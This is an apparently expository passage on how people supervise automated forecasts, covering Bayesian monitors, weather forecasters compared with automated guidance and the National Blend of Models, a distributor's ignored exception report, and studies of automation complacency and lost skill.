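Suppose nobody knew about the customer, and sales dropped from about 100 to 80. The program might compare three explanations, with prior probabilities of 94 per cent for an ordinary month, 3 per cent for a one-off disturbance and 3 per cent for a lasting change of level. It allows an extra standard deviation of 20 in the noise for a disturbance, and in the level for a lasting change.

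A drop of 20 is rare in an ordinary month, so the probability of that explanation falls to about 9 per cent. The probabilities of a lasting change and a one-off disturbance rise to almost 46 per cent each, because both fit a single low figure equally well. The next month's sales can help distinguish between them. If sales are 81 and no new event has occurred, the probability of a lasting change rises above 99 per cent, whereas if sales are 99, the probability of a one-off disturbance rises to 82 per cent.

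One of Oakley's patients had a false spike in urine output at hour 25 and a lasting change at hour 71. Both readings were ambiguous when they arrived, and each time the next hourly reading was enough to show what had happened. IBM's advice to wait one more period after an alarm follows similar reasoning, but a multi-process model assigns a probability to each explanation during the wait.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With three possible explanations for each month, there are nine possible histories after two months and 59,049 after ten. Programs keep the number manageable by merging older histories into an approximation.

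### West's monitor

Mike West (1986), in *Bayesian model monitoring*, proposed a simpler check that needs no list of possible events. It compares the working model with a single, vaguer alternative, which may make the same forecast with a wider spread. The comparison uses a *Bayes factor*:

H = probability of the new figure under the working model ÷ its probability under the alternative

(Strictly, these are probability densities.) Let e be the forecast error divided by the forecast's standard deviation, and let the alternative's standard deviation be k times as wide. For normally distributed errors,

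H = k × exp(−½ × e² × (1 − 1/k²))

With k at 3, a perfect forecast gives an H of 3, which favours the working model. H falls to 1 when the error reaches about 1.6 standard deviations, and to 0.135, Oakley's alarm threshold, at about 2.6. In the customer example, sales of 80 are 3.7 standard deviations below the forecast, so H is less than 0.01 and the alarm goes off at once.

Smaller errors can also add up to an alarm, because the monitor keeps a running product, L:

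L this month = H this month × the smaller of 1 and last month's L

An error of 1.9 standard deviations gives an H of 0.60. One such error would not set off the alarm, but four in a row reduce L to 0.60, 0.36, 0.22 and then 0.13, just under the threshold. Whenever L rises above 1, the calculation restarts the next month, so a long run of good forecasts cannot delay the alarm, as it can with the simple tracking signal.

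The formula squares the error, so it ignores whether sales were too high or too low. The monitor can therefore detect that demand has become more erratic even if the errors cancel out, a case that a tracking signal would miss. A forecaster who is more concerned about bias can choose an alternative with a different mean instead. If that mean is h standard deviations higher,

−log H = h × (e − h/2)

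Multiplying the Bayes factors is then equivalent to subtracting h/2 from every error and adding up the results, which is a one-sided cusum test. *A Bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums* (1994) likewise treats a one-sided cusum as a series of sequential tests, in which a test may reach a decision or continue after each new figure.

### Responding without a person

The monitor only raises an alarm. West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, combined it with an automatic response that rejects outliers and adapts the model to abrupt changes. The response uses two of the interventions available to a forecaster, discarding and widening.

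In the customer example, the program could discard the surprising 80, keep its estimate of the level at 100 and add 100 to the estimate's variance for the next month in case the low figure was the start of a lasting change. The estimate then drops to 85 if the next figure is 81, but only to 99 if the next figure is 99. Trigg and Leach's adaptive smoothing had no such protection against a single unusual order.

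The program still acts later than an informed person would. The forecaster who knew about the customer had an estimate of 78 after the first low month, while the automatic response reached 85 only after the second. The program also can't distinguish a lost customer from a postponed order on the basis of one low figure. People therefore remain useful before the alarm, when they know about a coming event, and after it, when they can find out the cause.

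Automatic monitoring also improves forecasts in ordinary months. Forecasters often set the drift with a *discount factor*, and the program divides the variance C by this factor to get R. A factor of 0.8, which Oakley used for the level, increases the variance by a quarter between readings. Oakley's patients had so many sudden changes that the best single factor was rather low, which made the forecasts too uncertain in quiet periods. With a monitor to detect the sudden changes, the forecaster can choose a higher factor and get steadier forecasts the rest of the time. IBM had combined a low α with a tracking signal for much the same reason.

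### Use in practice

In *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* (1989), West and Harrison wrote that the needs of working forecasters had driven much of the technical development. The mathematics was still a barrier, because a forecaster with a level, a growth rate and twelve seasonal effects has to consider how uncertain each one is and how they are related. Software could do the calculations, and West, Harrison and Andy Pole produced a package called BATS (Bayesian Analysis of Time Series). It accompanied their practical textbook, *Applied Bayesian Forecasting and Time Series Analysis* (Pole, West and Harrison, 1994).

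Some commercial planning software also uses the approach. Infor's *Bayesian theory and Dynamic linear model overview*, a documentation page for its Demand Planning product, describes a forecasting engine called BATS that uses the dynamic linear model to include and quantify subjective input. The page shows that planners can use the method, but not how many do or whether their forecasts improve.

Infor gives the example of a new snack flavour, which has no past sales. The planner may base the first estimate on the launch of an earlier flavour, then revise it using early sales. If the planner expects to sell 50 packs with a standard deviation of 20, and the noise variance is 25, first-month sales of 30 lower the estimate to 31. The prior provides a forecast for the launch, but its influence falls quickly as sales data arrive.

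Other users also valued the method for short or unstable histories. *Forecasting* (1983), a paper for actuaries, contrasted it with the popular methods of Box and Jenkins, which need a long series to choose a model and another batch of data to change it. The paper called those methods "essentially rigid", but it was arguing for the Bayesian alternative. Spedding and Chan (2000), in *Forecasting demand and inventory management using Bayesian time series*, used Bayesian forecasting for a high-technology manufacturer whose products had short lives, long lead times and fewer than 100 past observations.

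Most of the early evidence consists of worked examples. Harrison and Stevens applied their models to four series in a companion to the 1976 paper, and West and Harrison presented two applications in 1986 and used two series in 1989. Such examples can show that a model adapts after an intervention, but not how often forecasters' beliefs are right.

Medical researchers also tried the methods on patients. In 1983 West and several colleagues published work on using a multi-process model to monitor kidney transplants. Oakley's later study had 2,389 heart-surgery patients in its validation group, far more than the number of series in the industrial examples, but its main results came from a model without interventions or a monitor. Twelve hours into intensive care, that model predicted that 153 patients would develop severely low urine output, and only 61 did. After 24 hours the figures were 91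 and 57.

Oakley attributes the excess partly to patients' recovery from the immediate effects of surgery and partly to treatment. When clinicians saw a patient's urine output falling, they gave fluids or drugs, and a successful treatment made the model's prediction wrong. A feed-forward intervention could have allowed for the treatment, but the records did not include the strength of the fluids or the form in which patients received them.

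## Weather forecasters and improving automated guidance, 1977 to 2026

Harrison, West and their colleagues tested forecasters' interventions on only a few series. Weather services have a much longer record, because they forecast the same things every day and soon learn what happened. Since 1966 the US National Weather Service has compared the forecasts its local offices issue with the central forecasts those offices receive beforehand. People at a national centre wrote the central forecasts until computers took over between 1970 and 1972, according to Dallavalle and Dagostaro's *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*.

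Those computers used two methods. Numerical weather prediction starts from the measured state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate, in short time steps, how it will change. Model output statistics, or MOS, then corrects the result for each place, using equations fitted to past model forecasts and the weather that followed. If a model has usually been 3 degrees too warm in a valley, for example, MOS lowers its forecast there. Forecasters call these automated forecasts *guidance* and use them as a baseline, which they can override.

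### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, chief scientist for the weather service's Western Region in Salt Lake City, warned of "meteorological cancer" in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977). He meant that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. Snellman credited computers with the great improvement in forecasts since 1958, but he objected to managers who wanted people to forecast only the first few hours and publish the guidance unchanged for the rest.

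He thought the incentives already encouraged copying. Forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticized if they were wrong but seldom praised if they were right. He also suspected that copying was making forecasts worse. Forecasts for Chicago, for instance, had become slightly less accurate over six years before recovering, though he admitted he would need more information to be confident of the cause.

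In December 1975 his region began a contest to get forecasters to use their own skills again. It scored their rain probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Every week the region ranked its offices by how much their scores improved on those of MOS, because measuring improvement made wet and dry places comparable. To limit the work, it used only two stations in each office's area.

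That winter, forecasters issued the best rain probabilities in the region's history. For the second and third forecast periods, which reached about 40 hours ahead, they also improved on the guidance by more than ever before. This was a single winter with no comparison group, so the contest may not explain all of the improvement. But the result suggests that some forecasters had been copying guidance they could have improved.

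Snellman also compared forecasts for 16 airports between March and September 1976. Forecasters correctly predicted 28 per cent of the occasions when the cloud ceiling was below 1,000 feet, and MOS 11 per cent. Yet the two scored about the same on the weather service's standard measure. As with Gorr's crime forecasts, forecasts with similar overall scores could differ in the cases that mattered most. The 28 and 11 per cent figures include only hits, so they do not show whether the forecasters also raised more false alarms.

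Snellman's last concern was that forecasters who simply accepted the guidance until an emergency would be like athletes who played high-pressure games without ever practising.

About thirty years later, Harvey Stern of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology looked back at this warning in *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process* and pointed out that forecasts had kept getting more accurate instead of losing their earlier gains. But the guidance was improving too, so this does not show whether forecasters kept their skill. The gap between the forecasters' accuracy and the guidance's is more informative. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues found in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978* that local forecasters still beat the guidance nationally, by a margin that had generally shrunk over the five years.

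Dallavalle and Dagostaro compared forecasters with the automated guidance at 80 stations for the years up to 2004. Forecasters were consistently better at predicting maximum temperatures. For minimum temperatures, their lead was very small in the warm half of the year and shrinking in the cold half. A shrinking lead fits Snellman's warning, but forecasters whose skill had not declined would also lose some of their lead as the guidance improved and they had fewer errors to correct.

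These records also made forecasters look better than they were, because the official guidance was not always the best they had. From 1993 to 2002 the official guidance came from an older model, even when forecasters could consult newer ones. In the summer of 2002 the weather service switched to MOS based on its Global Forecast System (GFS). The official guidance for temperatures 60 hours ahead improved strikingly, and in each of the next three seasons the guidance beat the local forecasters on the chance of rain 36 to 48 hours ahead.

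### Forecasters against an average of models

In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics*, Baars and Mass (2005) tested human forecasts of temperature and rain against MOS forecasts for 29 places across the United States from August 2003 to August 2004. A simple average of the MOS forecasts from three models matched or beat the human forecasters at nearly all the locations. An average that gave more weight to the models that had done better in the past was more accurate still. People did best relative to MOS on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

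*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, a pilot study by Baars, Mass and Albright, found small differences between the two. It used 30 stations and four MOS forecasts between July and early November 2003.

| Forecast | Average temperature error, °F | Brier score for rain |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 2.35 | 0.094 |
| Average of the four MOS forecasts | 2.29 | 0.090 |
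| Best single MOS forecast | 2.56 | 0.093 |
| Worst single MOS forecast | 2.68 | 0.101 |

The forecasters predicted temperature clearly better than any individual MOS forecast, but their error was 0.06°F larger than that of the MOS average, a difference no user would notice. Their error was slightly smaller than the average's for the first day's maximum (2.04°F against 2.10°F) and larger for the third day's minimum (2.60°F against 2.43°F). The average was also more accurate on days when the temperature had changed by at least 10°F since the day before, with an error of 3.48°F against 3.64°F. So the forecasters' strength in unusual temperatures, which Baars and Mass found over the full year, may not extend to every sudden change.

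The pilot study also shows how much forecasters relied on MOS. Like the MOS average, their forecasts were too cool in summer and too warm in September. But their bias was slightly smaller each time, which suggests that they knew about the models' seasonal errors and corrected part of them.

### Which forecast people have to beat

Forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center, which issues national forecasts, seem at first to have done much better. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined their forecasts of where at least an inch of rain would fall in 24 hours. It used the threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of heavy rain divided by the total number of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms.

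Suppose that an inch of rain falls at 100 points on a map, and a forecast marks 100 points, 40 of them correctly. Its threat score is 40 ÷ (40 + 60 + 60) = 0.25. The GFS's first-day forecasts also scored 0.25 in 2012. A forecaster who improved on this by 30 per cent would score about 0.325, which is like marking 49 points correctly instead of 40.

Over two decades, people's first-day forecasts scored 20 to 40 per cent better than the GFS and another US model, the North American Mesoscale (NAM) model. Between 2008 and 2012, they also scored 5 to 15 per cent better than the main single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which was stronger than either US model. But for 2012, Novak and colleagues found no significant difference between the forecasters and an automated blend of several models that had been corrected for systematic errors.

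The results for maximum temperature were similar, with forecasters doing better than MOS but worse than the corrected average of the European centre's *ensemble*, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions.

| Automated forecast | What both predicted | Forecasters' result |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts from two US models | An inch of rain, day 1 | 20–40% better |
| Single forecast from the European centre | An inch of rain, day 1 | 5–15% better |
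| Corrected blend of several models | An inch of rain, days 1 and 3 | No significant difference in 2012 |
| MOS from the GFS | Maximum temperature, days 3–7 | 4–9% better |
| Corrected average of the European ensemble | Maximum temperature, days 5–7 | Significantly worse in 2012 |

How much the forecasters added depends on what they are compared with, because they could see all the main models. For rain more than 36 hours ahead, they relied almost entirely on blending model forecasts in their heads. For temperature, they set a weight for each model on a screen and then edited the result. Their lead over any single model therefore includes the benefit of blending, which a program can also provide. Comparing them with an automated blend removes most of that benefit and leaves what their judgement adds.

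The timing of the automated forecasts also affects the comparison. The GFS forecast was ready five hours before the forecasters issued their first-day rain forecast, and the NAM forecast was ready seven hours before, so the forecasters could use newer observations. The automated blend came out only one hour before theirs. However, the forecasters' preliminary temperature forecasts were 4 to 5 per cent better than a MOS forecast, even though the MOS forecast came out four hours later.

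Some evidence suggests that people might still be most useful in rare cases. Forecasters seldom changed a MOS temperature by more than 8°F, but when they did, they reduced the error by about 15 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent for small changes. They evidently recognised some of the days when MOS was badly wrong, but a corrected blend might have avoided part of the same error. Similarly, at 3 inches of rain a day, forecasters' first-day forecasts in 2012 beat the single models but not the blend.

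Novak and colleagues therefore considered it premature to claim that people were superior before they had beaten the best available guidance. They also warned that a long-run average can hide how well forecasters make the few decisions with serious consequences, such as whether a snowstorm will hit a city. Two years of data on two weather elements were not enough to show how good forecasters were at those decisions.

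Forecasters' lead over the European model had nearly doubled in five years. Novak and colleagues, drawing on their own experience at the centre, attributed this to forecasters starting from the best guidance and changing it only when they were highly confident.

Much of the computer's advantage comes from averaging, so a service can also include the human forecast in the average. Stern tried this in Melbourne with a program that averaged the official forecast and an automated one. In a year of forecasts up to seven days ahead, the official forecasts accounted for 33.4 per cent of the variation in the weather and the combined ones for 41.3 per cent. The two sources had been almost equally accurate in an earlier trial, but they often disagreed, so averaging cancelled some of their errors. Under this method people still make forecasts, but they don't decide the final one. Forecasters could not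 use the combined forecast as guidance because their own forecasts were already part of it.

### Changes stored apart from the forecast

The Weather Company, a private firm based in Atlanta, wanted to keep people involved without making its forecasts wait for them. Under its old system, forecasters edited the guidance before publication, which added at least two hours. Rose, Eck and colleagues (2015), in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)*, describe the replacement that the company launched in July 2014. It works as follows:

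1. A program blends model forecasts into an hourly forecast for the whole world, on a grid with points 4 kilometres apart, and updates it without waiting for anyone.
2. A forecaster who sees a problem draws an area on a map and chooses a rule for it, with a start time and an end time.
3. When the forecaster submits the rule, the system stores it in a database, apart from the model forecast.
4. When an app or website requests the forecast for a place, the system takes the latest model forecast, applies any rules in force for that place and time, and sends the result.
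5. After the end time, the rule no longer applies.

A filter is a rule that changes the numbers. Rose and colleagues give the example of a fictional forecaster, Marco, who expects a cloudy night near the Great Lakes to stay close to freezing. He sets a filter that raises any temperature of 31°F or below to 32°F, but only where clouds cover at least 75 per cent of the sky. If the model forecasts 28°F, users see 32°F. If a new run an hour later gives 34°F, users see 34°F, whereas an ordinary override of 32°F would have hidden the new forecast. Forecasters can also leave the numbers unchanged and add a phrase, such as "scattered frost", or write a short message to the public.

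Some filters adapt less well. Marco raises the chance of rain by about 20 per cent where he expects a storm that the short-range forecast has put too far north. If the next model run puts the storm in the right place, the filter still raises a chance that is already correct. Fildes and colleagues described this double counting in company forecasts, but here the model's correction comes after the person's.

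A filter's end time limits such mistakes. Marco gives his thunderstorm filters only a few hours, so they lapse if nobody has time to review them. Another filter rules out freezing rain in the western mountains for days four to seven of the forecast. Marco spends about 60 per cent of his shift on the system. Rose and colleagues describe changes as routine in the United States and Europe, especially for the first 48 hours, but do not count them.

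In June 2015 the company surveyed its forecasters in Atlanta. Several liked the speed of the new system. One used to need up to two hours to prepare the first 60 hours of forecasts for a third of the country and now felt confident after about 30 minutes. Several had found it hard to give up control. The forecaster who now worked faster had struggled to believe that, under the old system, "I was not improving the forecast as much as I thought."

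The forecasters' main complaint was that they could not see what users were getting. Maps of the new forecast could take half an hour or more to appear, so forecasters clicked on one place after another to look for errors. One described the chance of rain at a single place going from 80 to 20 to 60 per cent as new model runs arrived. Some complained that managers discouraged corrections that made the published maps look ragged, even when they improved the forecast. One forecaster worried that letting the model do most of the work could cause what Snellman called "meteorological cancer" in 1977.

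Rose and colleagues compare results before and after the launch. Temperature and precipitation forecasts improved, but the researchers attribute much of the gain to the new blending program, so the comparison does not show how much the forecasters added. The company could have measured this by scoring every forecast with and without the forecasters' rules, because the model forecasts are separate from the forecasters' changes.

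### The National Blend of Models

The National Weather Service has 122 local offices, each responsible for the forecasts and warnings in its own area. If two neighbouring offices edit the guidance differently, the forecast temperature or cloud cover can jump at the boundary between their areas. Louis Uccellini, then the service's director, recalled in MetEd's training course *Introduction to the NWS National Blend of Global Models* that these jumps had been an important complaint against the service.

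The service responded with the National Blend of Models, which combines models from several countries into one corrected forecast. The first version went into operation in January 2016. The project's home page, the Meteorological Development Laboratory's *National Blend of Models*, says the aim is to give forecasters an accurate and consistent starting point. Rudack (2020), in *An Historical Overview of NOAA's National Blend of Models (NBM)*, cites Baars and Mass as part of the evidence that blending works better than any single input.

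According to Manikin and Rudack's *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, the program makes a temperature forecast by comparing each model's recent forecasts, generally from the past 60 to 120 days, with the best available record of what happened. It corrects each model's new forecast for its average error and gives more weight to the models that have recently done well. The records for visibility and the chance of rain aren't good enough for this method, so forecasters and researchers chose fixed weights for the models instead. Human judgement therefore enters those forecasts before anyone edits them.

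Errors from the past few months can be a poor guide when the season changes. If a model has been 4°F too cool all spring and then correctly forecasts 98°F for the first heat wave, the blend raises this to 102°F. A forecaster who knows how the correction works can spot this error and fix it. *Project: National Blend of Models (NBM) Temperature* describes a more general correction. Since the summer of 2018, the Colorado Basin River Forecast Center has calculated the blend's recent errors in its own area and automatically corrected the temperatures before its forecasters use them.

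By the spring of 2026, according to Manikin and Rudack, the blend was the official forecast for days four to seven across the mainland United States. The Weather Prediction Center makes only minor edits to it, in consultation with the local offices. For the first three days, the local offices still start from the blend and make their own changes, but the weather service plans a national process for those days too.

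It is much less clear whether the local changes help. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth (2017), in *Verification of the National Blend of Models*, compared the official forecasts with version 2.0 of the blend from July to October 2016. The two forecast temperature about equally well at 1,319 weather stations. The blend looked better on a grid covering the whole country, but the grid's "actual" temperatures were estimates, the same ones the developers had used to correct the blend. Huntemann and colleagues noted that the official forecasts did equally well against the grid and against the stations.

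The study by Huntemann and colleagues cannot show how much value forecasters add by editing the blend, because the forecasters were not editing the version their forecasts were compared with. That version, 2.0, became operational only in November 2016, after the comparison ended. To measure the forecast value added by today's edits, the weather service would have to save the version of the blend that each forecaster started from and compare its accuracy with that of the edited forecast, separately for ordinary and dangerous weather.

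### Machine-learned models and the forecaster's work

Version 5.0 of the blend went into operation on 5 May 2026. The Meteorological Development Laboratory's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) reports that it includes machine-learned weather models for the first time, one from the European centre and one from the United States. These models predict how the atmosphere will change from patterns in decades of past weather, rather than by solving the equations of physics at each step.

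These models are two of the blend's many inputs, so forecasters mainly encounter them as part of the starting point they already had, though a better blend would be harder for them to improve. The laboratory's announcement does not give the new models' separate effect on accuracy. Manikin and Rudack say the weather service also plans to use machine learning for the blending and correction themselves, and to predict high-impact events better.

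Version 5.0 also changed what forecasters can tell users. The previous version calculated the single most likely value separately from the range of possible values, so the two could contradict each other. In one snow forecast, the single value at 777 of 8,309 sites was higher than the amount that the same system gave only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. Version 5.0 takes most single values from the range, and in the same case no site had this problem.

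The range matters because much of a local forecaster's job is now advising emergency managers and other officials, as well as issuing warnings. For example, the new blend can calculate the chance that humidity will be 25 per cent or lower while the wind reaches at least 15 miles an hour, a dangerous combination for wildfires. A forecaster may then have to explain to a county official what that probability means for a decision about crews or evacuations.

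### Fewer routine edits, or more practice

Cliff Mass, co-author of the 2005 study, wants forecasters to spend much more of their time on such work. In *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1* (2018), Mass argued that they spent hours editing forecast maps for up to seven days ahead without, on average, improving them. He cited the weather service's own figures, in which the blend was at least as good as the official temperature forecasts up to a week ahead and better for rain.

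Mass wanted forecasters to supervise the automated forecasts and change them only on the rare occasions when they were failing. Forecasters could use the time saved to forecast the next few hours, study local weather, report model errors to developers, and help communities prepare for dangerous weather. Mass cited the October 2017 fires in California's wine country, which killed 44 people although the weather behind them was highly predictable. He believed better communication could have prevented such deaths.

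Mass also compared the weather service with private firms that had largely automated their forecasts. In Denver, Seattle and Washington DC, the weather service's forecasts did not rank among the four most accurate. Mass pointed out that the private firms also had better programs for correcting and combining models, which weakens the comparison as evidence against human editing.

Readers of his article raised two objections to relying on average errors. One asked whether anyone had compared people's and programs' largest errors. A program with a slightly lower average error could still be the worse choice if it failed badly in a few storms that a person would have caught. Another agreed that forecasters should intervene when the models fail, but expected those who no longer forecast routinely to become complacent and notice the failure too late. Novak and colleagues had raised a similar concern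 that forecasters could lose their skill at recognising when to intervene.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Snellman wanted forecasters to use computers more actively, and Mass wants them to step in when the computers fail. They disagree about whether people need to forecast on ordinary days to be ready for the days when the computers fail. None of these comparisons tests that directly, because none measures how similar forecasters with and without routine practice perform in severe weather.

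Forecasters can practice without editing every map. The 1975 contest needed forecasts for only two stations in each office's area, and the region could score them every week. An office could publish the blend on quiet days and still ask each forecaster for a few independent forecasts, which would show who could improve on it. Quiet days give little practice with ice storms or hurricanes, so forecasters would also have to work through past storms using only the guidance available at the time.

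## How supervision by exception can fail, from 1983

Weather forecasters who seldom change the guidance still see it every day, but the executive who supervised the forecasts at the car-parts distributor in Victoria saw only the parts on a monthly exception report. Snyder could describe how this arrangement failed because the company asked for his help again two years after he finished work on the system.

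### How Snyder's alarm worked

In 1985 the distributor had too much stock of many parts and none of others. Its Parts Development Manager, who was responsible for the inventory system, wanted to replace the employees' old rules of thumb with a computer system. He hired Snyder to design the forecasting.

Snyder decided against tracking signals because there was too little statistical theory to say where their limits should be. Instead he tested each part's latest error on its own:

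t = latest forecast error ÷ typical error estimated from earlier months

If nothing has changed, this ratio follows a t-distribution, which resembles the normal curve but makes extreme values more likely when the history is short. Suppose the forecast for brake pads is 60 sets too low and the typical error is 20, so the ratio is 3. With 24 earlier errors, chance alone would produce a ratio this far from zero in about 6 months out of 1,000. With only five, it would do so in about 30. A new part therefore needs a higher limit than an established one.

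The company's program used a simplified version of this test to choose the parts for the exception report and rank them.

### From the takeover to the shortages

The company was satisfied with the system for two years. Then it took over some major distributors in other states, which effectively doubled its market overnight. The exception report grew from a few pages to a printout centimetres thick.

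The executive understood that something was wrong but feared it might reflect on his performance. He also had other duties and no time to investigate every part. He shelved the printout and told nobody, hoping the problem would go away. The next month's report was just as bad, and he ignored that too. About two weeks later, stocks began to run out across the whole range. The Parts Development Manager learned of the problem only then, and he could not identify the cause.

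Assuming roughly 50 lines to a page and 100 pages to a centimetre, the executive's two centimetres of printout would hold 10,000 lines. Reading them at one minute per line would take 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. A normal report of 300 lines would take five hours.

### Separating the causes

The forecasts were too low because the system used Victoria's past sales to predict sales in a market twice the size. Snyder thought the company should ideally have added the new subsidiaries' sales records to its own and recalculated the forecasts. He accepted that incompatible computer systems might have made this difficult and expensive, but doubling all the old forecasts would have been fairly easy. The managers did not see the need because they believed the forecasts would adjust by themselves after a few months.

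This system hardly adapted, though that belief was reasonable because exponential smoothing does adapt. Choosing a separate smoothing parameter, α, for each of 60,000 parts would have taken too much computing, so Snyder tried different values on a small random sample and used the best one for every part. The best value was zero, which made each forecast a plain average of all past sales. Snyder later realised that this method was biased. A part's sales rose and fell over about ten years, but the company kept at most three years of data, in which demand looked steadier than it was.

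The table shows how different values of α would have affected the forecast for a part that sold 100 a month for three years and then 200 a month after the takeover.

| Method | Forecast after two months | Forecast after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (α = 0) | 105 | 114 |
| α = 0.1 | 119 | 147 |
| α = 0.2 | 136 | 174 |
| Doubling the forecast at the takeover | 200 | 200 |

Snyder recommended changing α to 0.1 or 0.2. Even at 0.2, the forecast would have been 64 units too low after two months, so a better α could not have prevented the early shortages. The zero caused more lasting damage. A plain average would have taken three years to close half the gap.

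The remaining causes were human and organisational. One man was responsible for reading the whole report, and he did not find the cause because he had no time to investigate thousands of parts. He could have told his manager about the size of the printout in a minute, but he kept quiet for fear of blame. His silence mattered so much because senior management had no other way to learn what was in the report.

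Speaking up at once would still not have prevented every shortage. Stocks began to run out about six weeks after the first huge report, and orders from Japan took about two months to arrive. But if the company had doubled its orders on the day of that report, the shortages would have ended much sooner.

### What a total count would have shown

Someone reading the report line by line would have looked for a separate explanation for each part. Counting the lines would have pointed to a common cause, because unrelated accidents could not plausibly explain a jump from a few hundred lines to 10,000.

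Two other simple figures would have helped to identify the cause, without anyone investigating individual parts. The first is the share of flagged parts that sold more than forecast. In an ordinary month some sell more and others less, but after the takeover nearly all would have sold more. The second is total sales divided by total forecasts, which would have been about 2 and so would also have suggested doubling the forecasts.

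The totals also cover parts that are missing from the list. A part that normally sells one unit a month may sell two by chance, so if its demand doubled, that would probably not trigger an alarm. Its forecast would be as wrong, in proportion, as the others. Correcting only the flagged parts would leave thousands of such forecasts too low.

A count of flagged parts is less useful for detecting a small change that affects every part. Suppose errors are normally distributed and the program flags those beyond 2.8 standard deviations in either direction. Out of 60,000 parts, it flags about 307 by chance. If demand for every part then rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the count increases only to about 431, which a supervisor might mistake for the effect of a busy month. The average signed error, measured in each part's own standard deviations, moves from about zero to 0.3. That is a huge change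 for an average of 60,000 parts, unless something like a public holiday has affected many of them at once. A supervisor therefore needs both the count and the average signed error.

But the executive could already tell from the thickness of the printout that something was wrong, so an alarm that counted the lines and alerted only him would have added little. Snyder concluded that manual correction can break down when users do not fully understand their system, and that some of the adaptation should be automatic. He did not propose a total-count alarm.

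### Bainbridge's ironies

Six years before Snyder wrote up the case, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a more general problem with leaving people to handle a system's failures. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest. People then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

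Taking over requires skills that people lose without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new setting in a few steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Yet something has usually gone wrong when operators take over, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

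Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over suddenly does not have that preparation.

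By 1983, psychological experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

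Bainbridge supported her argument with other people's studies, and parts of the argument do not apply to forecasting. A planner has hours or days to correct a forecast, so fine control and quick reactions matter little. The loss of knowledge is more relevant, because a planner who never makes a forecast may not know how quickly the model adapts. The distributor's managers misunderstood this.

Snyder's case is a better example of Bainbridge's point about workload than of lost skill. The executive had a few hundred exceptions to practise on every month, and he recognised the failure when it came, but the system gave him far more work than usual just when he needed more time to think.

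She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The same can happen when an adaptive forecast follows corrupted sales data. As the forecast moves towards the false figures, the errors shrink and the part drops off the exception report, although the forecast is still wrong.

### People who stop checking

People may also miss a failure because they have stopped looking for one. Aviation researchers call this *complacency*. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in two experiments with 40 people on a simple computer flight simulator (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993).

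An earlier account, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment with 24 adults. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks, while an automatic system monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The system usually detected and corrected the malfunction. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. This resembles a missed fault in forecasting, because no alarm directs the person to the problem.

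For some participants, the system consistently caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the varying system soon noticed more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among those with a constant system. In the full study, the difference was substantial after about 20 minutes.

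Lack of skill cannot explain this result, because both groups had detected malfunctions about equally well when they did the task by hand. The researchers had also told everyone that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. When the system shut down for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

Surprisingly, people with the constant 56 per cent system did no better than those with the constant 87.5 per cent system. This suggests that consistency made people complacent, whatever the level of reliability. But 24 people in four conditions is too small a sample to show that the level does not matter. The researchers suggested that complacency might also be a problem with systems at least 99 per cent reliable, which this experiment did not test. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*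 (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) later studied more reliable systems in a similar simulator and found that people's monitoring got worse as they gained experience.

The second experiment in the 1993 paper is the most encouraging for organisations. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The problem arose when monitoring competed with other work, as it did for the executive in Victoria. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes and failures were frequent, so the result does not show that someone could watch well for months while almost nothing went wrong.

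### Evidence of lost skill from medicine

Recent field evidence on whether automation reduces skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and some now use an AI program that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctor still examines every patient, unlike a forecaster who supervises by exception.

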